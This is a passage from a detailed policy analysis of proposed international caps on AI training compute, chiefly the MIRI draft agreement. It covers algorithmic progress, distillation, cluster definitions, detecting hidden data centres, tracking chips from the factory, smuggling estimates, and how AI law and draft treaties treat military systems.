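The evidence for this is thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP and that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Models have also continued to improve over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data seems to explain more easily. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the advance in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with the advance in open training data since 2019. The simplest reading of the result, which Patel and Han call naive, is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from data. If that is even half right, a cap would not restrict a large source of progress, because a developer can filter and rewrite text without a large training run.

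So g would probably be lower under a cap than it has been recently, but there is little reason to expect it to fall to 1.

### Limiting research as well as training

The MIRI draft tries to lower g directly by prohibiting research that would make training more efficient or lead towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues give three reasons why a cap alone would fail.

Steady progress would eventually make monitoring impossible. If g is 3, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks to a third of its size every year. The draft's floor of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single H100 within three years, and later to the level of ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

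Progress can also come in jumps. The 2024 study estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A jump might destabilize the agreement without the warning that steady progress would give the parties. Somebody might also find a different way to build AI that needs far less compute, which would make a cap on large training runs irrelevant.

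The formula shows roughly how much a research ban would have to slow progress. Cutting g from 3 to 1.5 would stretch the 4.2 years to about 11. For the hundredfold margin to last through a 20-year halt, g could be no higher than about 1.26. Either the ban would have to stop nearly all progress, or the parties would have to keep lowering the cap.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An unfamiliar technique in a training run's code would also be evidence of forbidden research, but only if someone supervises the run. MIRI admits it is gambling that no secret discovery will make a run below 10^22 FLOP dangerous.

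The objections are serious, and Scher and colleagues concede some of them. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and accept that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that one company with a superintelligence would concentrate power far more, but that argument will persuade only people who already think such a system is likely.

Deciding what counts as forbidden research is also difficult. A list of approved algorithms does not cover better data, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent". Cleaning up a large text archive for a search engine is much the same work as preparing training data.

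The ban also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it, a government could no longer learn much by interviewing a few thousand specialists, and MIRI accepts that checking compliance would become harder. OpenAI has said it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The prospect of automated research strengthens the argument for acting early, but the ban would still become less reliable as the AI systems already in use improved.

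### Getting more from models that already exist

A developer can also improve an existing model without more pre-training, most directly through post-training. According to Epoch AI, a 2023 study found that individual post-training techniques usually improved a model as much as using 5 to 30 times more training computation would. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the gain for the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to about 10 times more training computation on science and mathematics tests. An existing model trained with 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP on such tasks, although part of that gain comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model.

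The MIRI draft's limit on post-training, about an eighth of the compute DeepSeek appears to have used for R1, also weakens over time. Developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate g for it properly, but Anthropic has informally suggested 3. At that rate, in just under two years a developer could match R1's post-training without exceeding the limit.

Distillation takes even less computation. A developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). In an early example, the student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computation. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek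 instead trained the same base model directly with reinforcement learning.

The computation involved is tiny. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

A developer could repeat that ten times and still be below the 10^22 FLOP at which supervision begins under the MIRI draft. Aguirre's counting rule would cover this because it includes the teacher's computation, but to apply it, an inspector would first have to find out where the training data came from.

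Distillation transfers abilities from an existing model, and Epoch AI points out that it does not by itself let developers surpass the strongest model anyone has trained. Under a cap, it would help small runs approach the best existing models and then largely stop helping. How close they could get would depend on their developers' access to those models. Anyone can use a model whose weights are public, but a company that keeps its weights private can refuse to serve rivals, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees.

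Using more computation when a model runs also improves its performance without further training, and this computation does not count towards a training cap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index when it could reason at length and 41 when it could not. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* treats the expense as minor, citing a study in which AI models produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. A reader replied that cost does matter for the most difficult tasks that models can now do, and this seems right for anyone who wants to run a model on a large scale. Users pay for this computation with every task, and heavy use needs many chips, which inspectors can count.

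Specialised models may be dangerous in one field without being generally capable. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model described in *Science* in January 2025, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just over the MIRI cap. Its developers used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. That protein is harmless, but it shows that useful biological design is possible at around 10^24 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences (10^23 FLOP) than for others (10^26 FLOP). By contrast, the MIRI draft allows its technical body to exempt some activities, including medical technology, from the cap.

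### Whether computation measures risk

Sara Hooker bases a broader criticism on these routes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, so a fixed threshold will single out the wrong models. She recommends thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk. MIRI accepts much of this, citing her on the loose link between computation and capability, the unclear effect of post-training and of computation at the time of use, and the difficulty of defining what to count.

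Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds for a narrower purpose, as a first filter. They think evaluations of the model should then determine what the developer has to do. A filter can still be useful if it makes some mistakes, provided that it catches most of the models that matter.

Recent small models support Hooker's point about comparisons across years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same amount of computation to train. Alibaba's Qwen models improved in the same way over a much shorter period. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth as much as the older model, and outperformed it when used in reasoning mode. A run below MIRI's cap could now reach a level of ability that had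 required a run several times the cap. Some of the gain depended on larger models, because Alibaba distilled the small model from bigger ones in the same family. Under a cap, developers could use a model trained above it as a teacher only if that model already existed.

A compute threshold is also still useful as a first filter, but within limits. It can catch the first model to reach a new level of ability, because that model has usually been large, but it misses the later models that get there with less compute. Both Qwen models used less training compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so compute alone would not have brought either to regulators' attention. The filter gives regulators some months to study a new ability before it spreads, which is valuable if they use the time.

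This defence does not apply to a bare cap, which allows every run below the line without review. It fits the MIRI draft better, because Qwen3-30B-A3B would have fallen within the draft's supervised range. But inspectors would have had to recognise that the model was about to outperform one trained with ten times as much computation.

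## Counting divided runs and finding small facilities

Two research groups with 12 H100-equivalents each are below the MIRI draft's floor of 16, but if they train one model together, they use 24. An agreement with a size floor therefore needs a rule for when to add small computations together, much as the nuclear test treaties needed one for groups of explosions. The floor also depends on inspectors being able to find undeclared facilities just above it, which may be the harder problem.

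### When chips count as one cluster

An agreement can add up training compute or chips. California's law adds up the compute used to train a model, including later fine-tuning. The MIRI draft counts even searches for the best training settings as training if they update a model's parameters. But it limits each post-training run separately, and its definitions contain no express rule for adding up several rounds of post-training on the same model. A real treaty would need such a rule and could use California's wording.

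Adding up the compute used across a model's training runs requires a reliable history of the model, which normally comes from the developer. The MIRI draft relies more on counting chips. Its central term is the *covered chip cluster*, defined as any set of AI chips or networked cluster with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Parties must declare these clusters.

The draft measures capacity by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in the number format. For one H100 at FP16, and for 16 of them:

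990 × 16 = 15,840

16 × 15,840 = 253,440

The H100 is twice as fast in an 8-bit format, but each operation counts for half as much, so its rating is the same. Owners therefore cannot change a chip's rating by choosing another format.

Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between their host machines have a combined bandwidth above 25 gigabits a second.
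- Their owners have networked them to perform workloads together.

Scher and colleagues give the example of three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two of these servers hold exactly 16 chips and are not covered, but adding the third makes all 24 chips a covered cluster, even if the servers are not connected. Location and bandwidth are useful tests because an inspector can check them without knowing what the chips are computing. The limit of 25 gigabits per second is faster than home and ordinary office internet connections, so few people would exceed it by accident. The test of joint work covers the two research groups in different cities, but applying it requires evidence of what their chips were doing.

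Read literally, "any set of AI chips" could include machines with different owners and no connection to each other, though the examples suggest that Scher and colleagues meant chips in one place or on one network. The draft also doesn't say how close chips must be to count as in the same place, so an annex would have to specify whether two buildings on one campus qualify.

Article V also forbids parties to split up or reassign chips in order to bring a cluster below the threshold, and forbids anyone to rotate unmonitored chips among sites in order to defeat monitoring. These rules apply only if the chips were moved for that purpose, which can be hard to determine. A university might move a server to another department because it has run out of space, and an inspector would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

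The reporting requirements should make such judgements easier. Each party has 120 days to submit a register of the chips in its covered clusters, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The party must update the register at least every 90 days. It must also announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction.

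In April 2026, MIRI amended the definition in response to distributed training, in which chips at separate sites train one model over a network (MIRI, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, 2026). A cluster is now also covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

The memory limit matters most for chips that have a lot of memory for their speed. Someone who owns ten chips as fast as an H100 but with twice its memory must now declare them, which the old definition did not require. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. That figure is provisional because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales. The change probably also requires more harmless owners to declare their chips, because running large models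 takes memory too.

### What gives a facility away

A precise definition helps only with clusters that somebody declares or finds. In a July 2026 paper, Koopmanschap and Barten divided enforcement into three sub-problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and detecting existing capacity outside them. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by sub-problem and asked how well each would work as facilities get smaller. They considered only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

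As facilities get smaller, detecting hidden ones fails before monitoring known ones does. Inspectors in a monitored facility can watch every chip and, as a last resort, cut the power, which works about as well for 100 chips as for 100,000. Finding a hidden facility depends on signs that fade as it gets smaller. Yet the eight proposals give less attention to detection than to monitoring known sites.

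The most visible sign is cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and has to remove the same amount as heat, using cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out in a satellite image. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators and electrical substations when it maps data centres.

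A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents typically uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. A better camera, such as one on a drone, does not help much when the facility has no unusual external features.

Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. A data centre draws high, steady power day and night, but so does a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, a manageable number to inspect. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100-equivalents draw. A load of that size would also resemble those of millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

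The table lists these findings alongside the time each facility would need for a prohibited run. The times are based on FP8 and 50% utilisation, the assumptions Scher and colleagues made for 16 chips.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find it, if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 3 hours | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, by satellite | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
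| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder; resembles a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | 117 days | 320 years |

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000.

They also warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection stops working. With more effort, researchers might find smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. Scher and colleagues give a similar but vaguer ranking, in which sites of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find,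 sites of 1,000 are uncertain, and sites below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The error could also go the other way, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. A classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary buildings would send inspectors to 10,000 wrong addresses for every million ordinary buildings it checked. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI told readers that its search could miss many sites below 100 MW. That limit is ten times the satellite mark, but Epoch AI starts from news reports, permits and databases, and has no power to demand records or enter a building.

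The satellite detection threshold is also measured in megawatts, while the agreement's floor is set in computing speed. If new chips perform twice as many operations per watt, a 10 MW site will hold 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Satellites would then miss clusters with more computing power than those they miss now, even if the cameras and the classifier were unchanged.

People may notice facilities that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next, could work even when development takes place in relatively small clusters. It also suggests checking a declared data centre's design information, as nuclear inspectors do for the facilities they inspect, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to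 foreign inspectors for every cluster size down to 16 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. This seems right for any single site, but a state that ran many of them would need more staff and suppliers, any of whom might report the work. Nobody has tested how often or how soon people would do so.

### The price of a lower floor

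Whether these limits matter depends on the compute cap. Under the cap of 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, inspectors could concentrate on sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can find, because smaller sites would take years to exceed the cap. But even a facility with 100 H100-equivalents could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in four months. Inspectors enforcing that cap would therefore have to find facilities a hundred times smaller than satellites can reliably detect, and the draft sets its minimum facility size even lower, at 16 H100-equivalents.

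A low floor covers more potentially dangerous runs, but it forces inspectors to look for facilities that resemble ordinary buildings. They would have to ask hotels, clinics and warehouses for records or access, and nearly all of these places would turn out to be ordinary. A high floor avoids these searches but leaves more of the potentially dangerous runs unmonitored.

The higher cap may not stay adequate for long. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 10 a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of today's 10^27 FLOP runs after three years. At a factor of 3 a year, it would take a little over six years. Negotiators who chose the higher cap because it is easier to enforce would then face much the same search as under the MIRI draft, unless they had slowed progress.

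To manage the workload, Scher and colleagues propose starting with the largest clusters. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would take two years to find the remaining covered clusters. This order makes sense because a small number of very large facilities hold most of the chips and could break the cap fastest.

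But the timetable conflicts with Article V of the draft, which gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. Unless the deadline varied with cluster size, the parties would be in breach for most of the first two years. Scher and colleagues suggest such a staged deadline as an alternative, but concede that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

### Tracking chips from the factory

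The usual answer to the detection problem is for inspectors to track chips instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this approach, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect and partly because few companies make the chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The main complication is China's emerging domestic supply chain.

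Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, monitoring begins when a factory makes an AI chip's memory and logic parts. It continues through testing, packaging, sale and transfer until someone installs the finished chip in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Sales are normally allowed between parties and refused to countries outside the agreement. The Executive Council may also limit total production, so that no country can build up a large stock of chips and then withdraw.

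After chips are installed, inspectors must still check that they stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a simple method that could start at once, in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras. More advanced chips could be located by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response time puts an upper limit on a chip's distance from each server. That would spare the owner most inspection visits, but it requires better protection against tampering than current chips have.

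Tracking chips would make the search much easier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the parties need to look for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins. Tracking also works fairly well as the minimum size falls, because each chip has its own record. Diverting enough chips to matter gets easier when fewer are needed, but the method doesn't suddenly stop working at any particular size. Secret chip factories might eventually become possible, though for now they would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

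Tracking chips from the factory doesn't cover those that left before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide can be traced to the company that owns them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Although they describe these figures as chips, the underlying data, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

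Most of the untraced capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI thinks smaller cloud companies may own most of the NVIDIA chips in this group, but it lacks a full breakdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, since a cluster that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 minutes. The figures are also approximate. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed about 1 million H100-equivalents from the untraced group after finding that it had mistakenly counted Oracle's chips there.

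The location may also be unknown even when the owner is known. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A government could order the known owners to say where the rest are, and most companies would presumably comply.

Smuggled chips are harder to account for, because the seller's records don't show who ends up with them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Customs data also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

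These chips are missing from American records, but Chinese authorities may know where many of them are. If China joined an agreement in good faith, it could find and declare them. However, the United States would have no complete sales record to check the declaration against. China would have similar doubts about American chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how either country would check the other's declarations.

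Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if old chips soon make up a tiny share of the total. On their assumptions, even the low estimate of smuggled capacity would be enough for almost 2,500 clusters that could each reach the cap in 100 days. They propose that authorities review several years of sales records, question distributors and technicians, and pay owners to hand over their chips or move them into monitored facilities. Old chips would also go out of use over time, usually within a few years, though better algorithms would meanwhile make each remaining chip more useful.

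The size of this search depends heavily on when tracking starts. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter. At that rate of growth, about 60% of the capacity ever sold was sold in the last twelve months, and an agreement that began tracking a year later would have 2.5 times as much untracked capacity to account for.

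## How AI law and draft agreements treat military systems

Even if inspectors find a data centre on a military base, they need a legal text that limits what the armed forces may train there. The two main European texts on AI exclude military activity, and New York's law applies only to nongovernmental developers. Negotiators of a compute cap would probably start from similar wording. The scope of such an exclusion depends on whether it is defined by the operator, the purpose or the type of system.

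### The exclusion in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion depends on purpose, not on the operator or the type of system. The Act does not apply to a private contractor that supplies targeting software to an army. It does apply to France's Gendarmerie, which is part of the armed forces, when it uses AI for ordinary policing, because law enforcement is not an excluded purpose. The same image-recognition software can be excluded when used on a military drone but covered when used in a shopping centre.

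Under Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, and the company selling it must make it comply, though an army's use of it stays outside. A military system comes within the Act once somebody uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, and that user must ensure that it complies. If an army lent its drone software to a flood-rescue service for a week, the rescue service would have that duty.

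The recital defends the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. That is a fair argument about military use, since the laws of war already restrict how armed forces choose and attack targets. But those laws don't limit the size of the models an army may train, so the argument is a poor one for leaving military training out of a compute cap. Their nearest rule is Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state developing a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful.

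### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Early signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The convention covers activities in the life cycle of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

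Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention entirely, following a similar exclusion in the organisation's founding statute of 1949. Under Article 3(2), a party may choose whether to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities will still respect international law and the country's democratic institutions.

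Both paragraphs depend on the subject of the activity, which is close to a purpose test but looser than the EU's, because the word "exclusively" does not appear and "relating to" could be read broadly. A defence ministry might argue that a general-purpose model it has paid for relates to national defence even if hospitals will use it too. The convention's explanatory report narrows this somewhat by treating dual-use systems as covered by the convention insofar as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. A military system put to civilian use would therefore come under the convention for that use, but the convention has no equivalent of the recital's rule on who must then make it comply.

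### One model for an army and the public

Suppose a company uses the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example to train a general-purpose model with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells access to the public in Europe and licenses the same model to a European army. The AI Act still applies to the model despite the army's contract, because the model's purpose is not exclusively military. The company also has the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, because the training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. The table compares this case with three variations.

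| Case | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells one model to the public and an army | Model inside; the army's use outside | Public use inside; defence use outside |
| A company builds an AI system for an army alone | Outside | Outside |
| The army lends that system to a civilian rescue service | Inside; the rescue service must ensure compliance | Inside for the civilian use |
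| A defence ministry trains a model that only it uses | Outside | Outside |

The Act is less clear about general-purpose models sold only to armies. Its military exclusion, in Article 2(3), mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, whereas its exclusion for scientific research, in Article 2(6), mentions both. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to European armies would still have to meet the Act's duties for such models. A defence ministry would reply that Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, and that the recital's reasons for the military exclusion apply as much to a model as to a system built on one.

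The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention can treat military and civilian use separately because they mostly regulate systems after development. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The convention has a similar exemption for systems not yet made available, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

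A compute cap has to apply before training starts, and a single training run can't be divided between its later users. Exempting a system "in so far as" it is used for military purposes works for a drone program that spends one week with a rescue service. The same wording can't be applied to a company's run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP that will produce one set of weights for both military and civilian users. If a treaty exempted runs "exclusively" for military purposes, the company's run would be unlawful, but a run for the army alone would be lawful based on a stated intention. If it exempted runs by armed forces, the company could not train the model but the army could, even for civilian use. An exemption for a type of system, such as missile guidance, would be narrower, but inspectors would need a way to verify that a model was of that type.

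The recital's solution for military systems later used for other purposes would also fail under a cap on training compute. A company can bring a former military system into line with the AI Act by testing and documenting it late, but nobody can reduce the computation already used to train a model. If an army released a model trained above the cap, the only ways to restore compliance would be to delete it or stop people using it, and neither is realistic once the weights are public.

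### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting in Lima that November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The White House said the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That phrase covers development but doesn't limit the size of the models a government can train.

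Under President Trump, the talks have covered more subjects. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a wider dialogue on "superintelligence", or SI, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release". This comes closer to the training stage than the Lima statement did. But exchanging practices would not commit either side to a limit, and a model that an army keeps for itself may never be released.

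Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of the agreement from his remarks. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version might allow a drone to choose a single target on its own, since that choice is a military decision but probably not a major operation.

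The new understanding covers far more activity than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but its language is weaker, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds is "involved" even though it is much less clear that he is in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

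The understanding is also unwritten. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Chinese account of the meeting differs from Bessent's. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. Xi's words could cover military AI, since they cover all AI, and China may well accept Bessent's version, but a negotiator could not cite the Chinese account as evidence that China accepts it.

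A declaration attributed to Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin, which China published the same day, adds nothing on AI. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists its four subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and the prevention of nuclear war. The declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller. China might object to a compute agreement on similar grounds if it had fewer chips than the United States, although a cap on the size of each training run would set the same limit for both countries.

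Under these commitments, either army could still train a model of 10^27 FLOP, provided that a person gave the order to use it. The commitments are also difficult to check. An inspector can count chips, but checking whether a human decided on an attack requires knowing how a foreign army's command system works in wartime. The measures that do restrict computation are export controls that the United States imposes on its own. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. These controls may slow China's training of military models, but they do not limit American training.

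### The United Nations and REAIM

The wider diplomatic processes come somewhat closer to regulating development. In resolution 79/239, of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, including design and development. But the resolution applies existing law, which has no compute limit. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up resolution that arranged informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026.

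A separate group of government experts has worked for years on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments asked it to prepare elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. A general-purpose model on a server is not an autonomous weapon, though an army might later use it to build one.

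The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not. The document's principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and thorough testing. These rules are useful once an army has decided to field a system, but they don't limit how much computation it may use to train one. The loss of American support also suggests that a binding limit on military training would be much harder to negotiate than a voluntary code on use.

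### Armed forces in the draft compute agreements

Miotti's treaty addresses military systems most directly, since its cap of 10^24 FLOP applies to both civilian and military systems. A defence ministry could not claim an exemption based on its purpose or legal status.

Al Ramiah and colleagues leave more to later decisions. They would build limits into chips that work the same way whoever owns the chips. But they also envisage that "authorized actors" might operate large clusters above a set threshold, and they leave it to the governance rules to define who may have access to computation. An army would be limited if those rules allowed it only the same chips as everyone else, but in effect exempt if they made it an authorised actor.

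Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that depends on audits, so it would matter a great deal who audits a defence ministry. A government's own AI safety institute might find it awkward to order the country's army to stop a project, and rival states would have reason to doubt the institute's findings. The licences in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan raise the same difficulty if a government licenses its own forces.

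The MIRI draft binds governments as well as companies. In Article IV, each party promises "to not conduct" training runs above the caps. That promise covers its army, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, and none of the first five articles exempts armed forces. Under Article II, the parties must assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the Article IV limits without the technical body's authorisation. A navy that exceeded the cap without authorisation could therefore not defend itself by showing that it only wanted to track submarines.

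This strictness fits Scher and colleagues' concern that secret projects backed by member states are one of the main ways the agreement might fail. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they recognise the strategic importance of superintelligence.

The rules would have different effects on different military projects. An army that fine-tunes a model of 7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of its own reports would use about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, on the approximation of 6 operations per parameter per token. It would need no permission. If it fine-tuned a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, it would use

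6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP

A military training run below the post-training limit but above the monitoring threshold would have to go through the draft's approval procedure. The US military would have to give the technical body access to its code and data, and a Chinese inspector could refuse to approve the run. The Chinese military would face the same demands from the United States.

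Scher and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Their commentary lists classified data among the material that access controls must protect, along with health records, trade secrets and banking data, and the draft requires a log of who has had access. But these safeguards mainly protect against leaks by inspectors. They do less for an army that objects to a rival's officials seeing the data at all, and if the army refuses access, its training run can be denied.

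The draft offers two ways to soften its treatment of military work. One is paragraph 4 of Article IV, under which the technical body could make exceptions for training harmless military systems, such as navigation software for transport aircraft. But the United States and China could each veto an exception, so this is unlikely to work for any project that gives one of them an advantage over the other.

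Article VII(5) allows verification to differ at sites that are sensitive for national security. The caps still apply at these sites, so this is not a legal exemption. Its practical effect would depend on how much assurance the alternative method had to provide. If inspectors could not enter a weapons laboratory but could measure its power use and count its chips from records they trusted, they might still rule out a large training run. If they had to accept the host government's word, the site would be exempt in practice, and a government that wanted to break the cap could do so there.

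## What a military exemption does to a compute cap

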